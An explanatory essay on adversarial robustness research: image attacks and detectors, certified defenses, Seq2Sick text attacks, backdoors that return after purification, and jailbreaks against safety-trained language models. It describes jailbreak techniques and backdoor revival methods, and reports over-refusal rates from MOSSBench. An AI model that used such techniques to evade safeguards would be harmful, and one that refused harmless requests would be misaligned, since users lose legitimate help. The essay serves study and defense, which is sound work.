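A detector is meant to flag adversarial examples without changing the classifier. KD, one of the four in the survey, measures how close the network's internal representation of an image is to those of training images with the same predicted label. An image far from all of them is suspicious. LID and ReBeL also check for unusual patterns inside the network, and ODD uses a statistical test based on the directions in which adversarial examples lie.

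Li and colleagues report an AUC for each detector, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen natural image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, ODD had an AUC of 0.963, but it caught only 5.9% of the attacks when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of natural images.

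Suppose a service receives 10,000 natural images and 100 adversarial ones. The table shows what ODD would do at the three thresholds in the survey.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 5% | 500 | 82 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

The AUC is high because almost every attack looks more suspicious than 90% of natural images. But a service that can tolerate few false alarms has to set its threshold at the most suspicious 1% of natural images, and most attacks fall below that. ReBeL did better at that threshold but still caught only 19.1%. Results also varied with the attack. At a 1% false alarm rate, ODD caught 59.1% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10, and ReBeL caught 30.9%.

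The survey describes none of the attacks in this comparison as adaptive. C&W, FGSM and PGD try to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can try to fool both at once. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017. LID, ODD and ReBeL came later, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen recent defenses, including ODD.

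### The limits of adversarial training

Among defenses without a proof of robustness, Cheng's teaching focuses on adversarial training. In the schedule for the 2023 HKUST course *COMP 6211I Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cheng (2023) assigned three papers for the class on test-time defense. They were Madry's paper, the paper that introduced TRADES, and a paper on making adversarial training faster, and none was about projection or detectors.

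Cheng's seminar slides list dependence on an attack and lower accuracy on ordinary images as limitations of adversarial training. In the CAT experiments, standard adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of VGG-16 from 93.34% to 80.32%. TRADES lets the developer adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but doesn't remove the trade-off.

In the SPROUT experiments, training VGG-16 for ten passes through the data took about 147 seconds with ordinary training and 1,327 with adversarial training. Using FGSM instead of PGD takes less computation, but Li and Qin, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a lecture on Cheng's website, warn that stronger attacks such as C&W easily defeat networks trained with FGSM.

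Training against one kind of attack may also leave a network vulnerable to other kinds. Xia and colleagues added attacks that limit the total change across all pixels but can change a few pixels a lot. The share of images that ordinary adversarial training protected against every attack then dropped from 56.5% to 3.5%. No single attack in this group reduced accuracy below 41.9%, but different attacks fooled different images. Dong and colleagues judged attacks one at a time, which may be why they were more optimistic about robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

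### Certified defenses

Cheng's slides present verification as the way to avoid this dependence: "A verified model cannot be attacked by any attacks (including unforeseen ones)". This is true only within the budget and distance measure that the proof covers. The slides list two approaches. One computes bounds on a network's scores for all inputs within the budget. The other is randomized smoothing, which had its own class in the 2023 course.

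Randomized smoothing resembles Random Self-Ensemble, but it adds noise only to the input and counts labels instead of adding up scores. The classifier trains on noisy images. To classify a new image, it labels many noisy copies and compares the two most common labels. It returns no label if the lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 copies and a significance threshold of 0.001, a 70–30 split would produce a label, but a 60–40 split would not.

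The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the vote. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and $p$ is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the prediction. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The classifier has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

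A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 would cover changes of only about 3/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74. Certification can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with certified training for changes of up to 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 66.3%, while Madry's adversarial training, which was designed for 8/255 but provides no proof, had 87.3%.

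## 2020–2026: what carries over to language models

Cheng's course slides on attacks are almost entirely about images, but the last slide lists text classifiers, sequence-to-sequence models and dialogue systems as other candidates for the same kind of testing. A sequence-to-sequence model reads one string of words and writes another. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), published at the AI conference AAAI in 2020, attacked models that translated English into German or summarized news text. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, have since replaced the type of model the paper mainly tested.

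### From pixels to words

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but there is no equally small change to a word. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient shows which way to move those numbers, but almost every point the attacker could move to corresponds to no word. One workaround is to find the best point and then substitute the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 100 texts, aiming to make chosen words appear in the summary, and it failed on all 100.

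Seq2Sick instead returns to real words after every gradient step. It minimizes

$$L(X + \delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $\delta_i$ is the change to it, and $W$ is the vocabulary. The loss $L$ is high until the output is what the attacker wants. The second term adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so most words stay as they were. The third keeps the altered embeddings close to real words.

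The table gives the share of texts on which the attack succeeded, then the average number of words it changed. The ranges cover three summarization datasets.

| Attacker's goal | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 84–86%; 2.2–2.9 words | 89.4%; 3.5 words |
| One chosen word in the output | 99.6–99.8%; 2.0–2.3 words | 100%; 1.8 words |
| Two chosen words | 88–97%; 5.0–5.6 words | 91.0%; 4.0 words |
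| Three chosen words | 37–43%; 8.9–9.4 words | 69.6%; 5.3 words |

These changes are much easier to see than altered pixels. The sentences for translation had 11.5 words on average, so changing 3.5 of them alters almost a third. In one example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". Cheng and colleagues checked whether the changes preserved meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 texts, and its classification changed for only 2.2%. Sentiment is a poor measure of meaning, though. One altered text has "nordic detectives" where the original had "congolese rebels".

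Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, because people can spot the changes to the input and because the attacker has to hit one output among a nearly infinite number. The second reason depends on the attacker's goal. They left out attacks that only need to change the output in some way, which are the closest equivalent to making an image classifier choose any wrong label, because their method could easily succeed every time.

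The first reason doesn't apply to chatbots either. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers don't need to keep the prompt close to an innocent original, so it has no perturbation budget and can be as long and strange as they like. *DrAttack* (2024), which Cheng co-wrote, found that jailbreaks could get past the safety measures of language models.

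### Backdoors that come back

Developers try to prevent harmful answers by giving a finished model extra training. Cheng and four co-authors used backdoors in image classifiers to examine whether extra training removes a bad behavior or only hides it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and usually gives them all the same false label. A network trained on this data classifies normal images correctly but assigns almost any image with the patch to the class the attacker chose.

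A defender can try to "purify" such a network by fine-tuning it or removing some of its neurons, using a few clean images. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retested five purification methods. All five had seemed to work because the triggers almost never succeeded afterwards. One of them, feature shift tuning, was their own method, which ML Anthology lists as a 2023 paper by four of the same five authors.

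For the retest, they trained each purified network for five more passes through 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. These few were less than 1% of the triggered images that had planted the backdoor. A network that had never had a backdoor barely learned one from this data, but the purified networks relearned theirs quickly. The attack success rate returned to about 85% on average in networks purified by feature shift tuning, and to about 82% in those purified by a pruning method.

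Min and colleagues also purified networks using the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender could not normally do. These networks stayed safe after retuning. On CIFAR-10, in one setting, the attack success rate was 1.3% before retuning and 2.2% after, so a lasting repair is possible.

Retuning requires control over the network's weights. For attackers without that control, Min and colleagues trained a small generator that adds a perturbation of up to 16/255 to each triggered image, chosen so that the purified network responds as the retuned one would. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. Training the generator requires a retuned copy of the network, so the attacker must first obtain a copy or train the generator using a different network, although Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries. Perturbations prepared against one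 purification method had an average success rate of 32% against the others.

To explain the difference, they blended the weights of each purified network with those of the original backdoored one. With most methods, the backdoor began to return at around an even blend. With exact purification, it stayed away until the backdoored network contributed over 80%. Their repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), therefore tries to push the weights further away. It uses reconstructed triggers, and each update is

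$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}\right),$$

where $W_0$ is the backdoored network, $W$ the current one, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\rho$ the size of a step back towards $W_0$. The gradient comes from a network with more of the backdoor left in it, so training continues to correct a problem that the current network no longer shows.

On CIFAR-10, PAM cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retuning raised it to only 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, clean accuracy fell by about five points and the attack success rate after retuning was 7.5%. These tests used the same retuning attack that had exposed weaknesses in the other methods, not one designed to beat PAM.

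Min and colleagues experimented only on image classifiers and left language models to future work. They connect the two subjects by citing evidence that safety fine-tuning can leave harmful knowledge in a model, which more fine-tuning or unusual inputs can bring out. Cheng presented the backdoor results in a talk that November. The talk's abstract, Penn State's *Post-Hoc Security in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), is one of the few places where Cheng discusses defenses in general. In it, Cheng describes existing defenses, "even those widely adopted", as "frequently bypassed by more sophisticated attacks", and proposes adding tools for use after a breach, such as ways to trace where AI-generated content came from.

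### Why refusal training fails

Refusal training, the usual safety training for language models, pairs harmful requests with short refusals. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, ICML 2025), which Cheng co-wrote, applied it to Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger of the two training sets had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter model then gave harmful answers to 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests, but to 45.5% of those inside popular jailbreak templates.

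Wang and colleagues tested whether the model was unable to recognize the jailbreaks or just failed to use what it knew. They sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful only if none was safe. With 8 samples, the success rate of the templates fell from 45.5% to 20.5%, and with 64 it fell to 5.0%. They concluded that the model knows enough about safety, but that refusal training doesn't reliably bring out that knowledge.

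The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A model that randomly refuses 5% of the time has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries. Repeated sampling also helps the attacker, who needs only one harmful answer.

Their second argument concerns the model's internal activity. They use an informal bound from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

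Here $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ are the failure rates on new attacks and on the kind of request used in training, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two, and $\lambda$ is an error that training cannot remove. In plots of the model's activity, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, while jailbreaks were mixed in with harmless requests. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut of matching surface features of the training requests. More data of the same kind did not reliably help. Training on 5,000 harmful requests instead of 800, with more harmless ones too, lowered the success rate of past-tense jailbreaks from 66% to 50% but raised the templates' success rate from 31.5% to 45.5%.

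### Training a model to reason first

Their alternative teaches the model to think about each request before answering. It starts with guidelines for working in steps, considering several approaches, criticizing one's own reasoning and giving that reasoning a safety score between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues put the guidelines in front of each harmful request and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a response. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another that the answer was a refusal. The researchers discarded responses that failed either check.

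Finally, they removed the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tuned the Llama models to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. This step, called context distillation, is meant to make the models follow the guidelines without having them in the prompt. The reasoning is hidden from the user.

In an early version, the model once gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. Wang and colleagues added a rule that the model must check its lowest score and refuse if that score is bad. In a smaller experiment, template attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time after refusal training and 30.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone, so reasoning by itself barely helped. Adding self-criticism lowered the rate to 11.0%, and adding the final rule lowered it to 4.5%.

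The main results below show the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The plain requests come from two public benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench.

| Attack (number of prompts or tasks) | Refusal training, 8B | Refusal training, 70B | Safety reasoning, 8B | Safety reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (200) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
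| Popular jailbreak templates (200) | 45.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests presented as a cipher (200) | 58.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in the past tense (100) | 50.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive framing (50) | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR, an automated attack (50) | 96.0% | 94.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% |

The improvement over refusal training is large, but these models started with no safety training. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained for safety, the success rate of persuasive framing fell only from 32% to 26%. Two existing methods did much better on the same model. Latent adversarial training cut the rate to 2%, and representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, cut it to 4%.

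Latent adversarial training is the method most similar to the image defense. It perturbs the network's internal activations instead of the words. Because activations are continuous, small gradient steps work on them as they do on images. Wang and colleagues suggest combining latent adversarial training with their own method.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Cheng does not seem to have compared image and language defenses in any 2026 paper, talk or interview. ML Anthology's one 2026 entry for Cheng is about training web-browsing agents. The comparison with adversarial training below is therefore an inference from separate studies, not Cheng's own.

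Unlike adversarial training, safety reasoning uses no jailbreaks in training, only plain harmful requests, so every kind of jailbreak in the table was unfamiliar to the model. In that respect, the test is harder than the usual one for image classifiers, which are often tested on the same PGD attack used to train them. But the training also never searches for the model's worst failures.

Five of the six attacks are fixed lists of prompts, written without reference to the model under test. The sixth, PAIR, uses a second language model to read the target's answers and revise its prompts, with at least 60 attempts per task in these tests. It had the highest success rate of the six against both models trained to reason. But PAIR is a general-purpose attack, not one designed around the reasoning step or the safety score. Wang and colleagues left out white-box attacks because they consider black-box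 ones more practical. By the standard that exposed obfuscated gradients in 2018, these results don't show how robust the method is.

Wang and colleagues did show that a defender can respond quickly. Most successful PAIR prompts set up a fictional role or scenario, so they put a guideline about such prompts in front of each request. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% on the smaller model and from 58% to 4% on the larger one. However, they wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, and an attacker who knew about it could change approach too. An independent retest, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

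### What safety costs on harmless requests

Safety reasoning did not make the models worse at ordinary tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2% on tests of coding, mathematics and tool use with safety reasoning, compared with 73.5% with refusal training. But these tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, the kind an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Cheng co-wrote for ICLR 2025, contains 300 such requests, each with an image. A third show something that only looks risky, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. Another third show harm to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. The rest can be misread in an absurd way. In one, a girl holds a parrot, and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

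Language models helped draft the scenarios, and people removed the unnatural or harmful ones. Five outside reviewers then rated each request. For 9% of the requests, a majority thought an AI could not answer without providing harmful content, so a refusal rate of a few percent is not clearly a fault.

The table shows how often some of the 20 models refused, according to human judges. All of them date from 2024 or earlier.

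| Model | Looks risky | Opposes harm | Absurd misreading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 46% | 95% | 88% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, developer access | 4% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, developer access | 56% | 76% | 64% | 65.3% |
| Gemini Advanced, website | 45% | 65% | 78% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, developer access | 14% | 8% | 2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, open model | 11% | 12% | 25% | 16.0% |

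Li and colleagues also made harmful versions of the requests, and found that models that refused more of these tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too. They call this a preliminary sign of a trade-off. The models differ in many other ways, but an experiment with a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also suggests a trade-off. Instructions that emphasized safety made it refuse many more harmless requests.

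Robust image classifiers have a similar drawback. In the CAT experiments, adversarial training lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy by 13 points. That drop isn't directly comparable to Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate, because clean accuracy covers ordinary images, while Li and colleagues chose requests likely to trigger a refusal. Claude 3 Opus refused three-quarters of those requests, but a smaller share of what people normally asked it. The image experiment also compares the same network with and without the defense, while the refusal rate has no such baseline. Refusing a harmless request is more like a detector's false alarm, and how much it matters depends on how often such requests come up.

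Some of these refusals happen because the model misunderstands the image. Li and colleagues took 30 refused requests and gave Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro a correct description of each picture. The description often resolved the cases that only looked risky. The models mostly still refused the other two kinds of request, even when they were also told what the user wanted.
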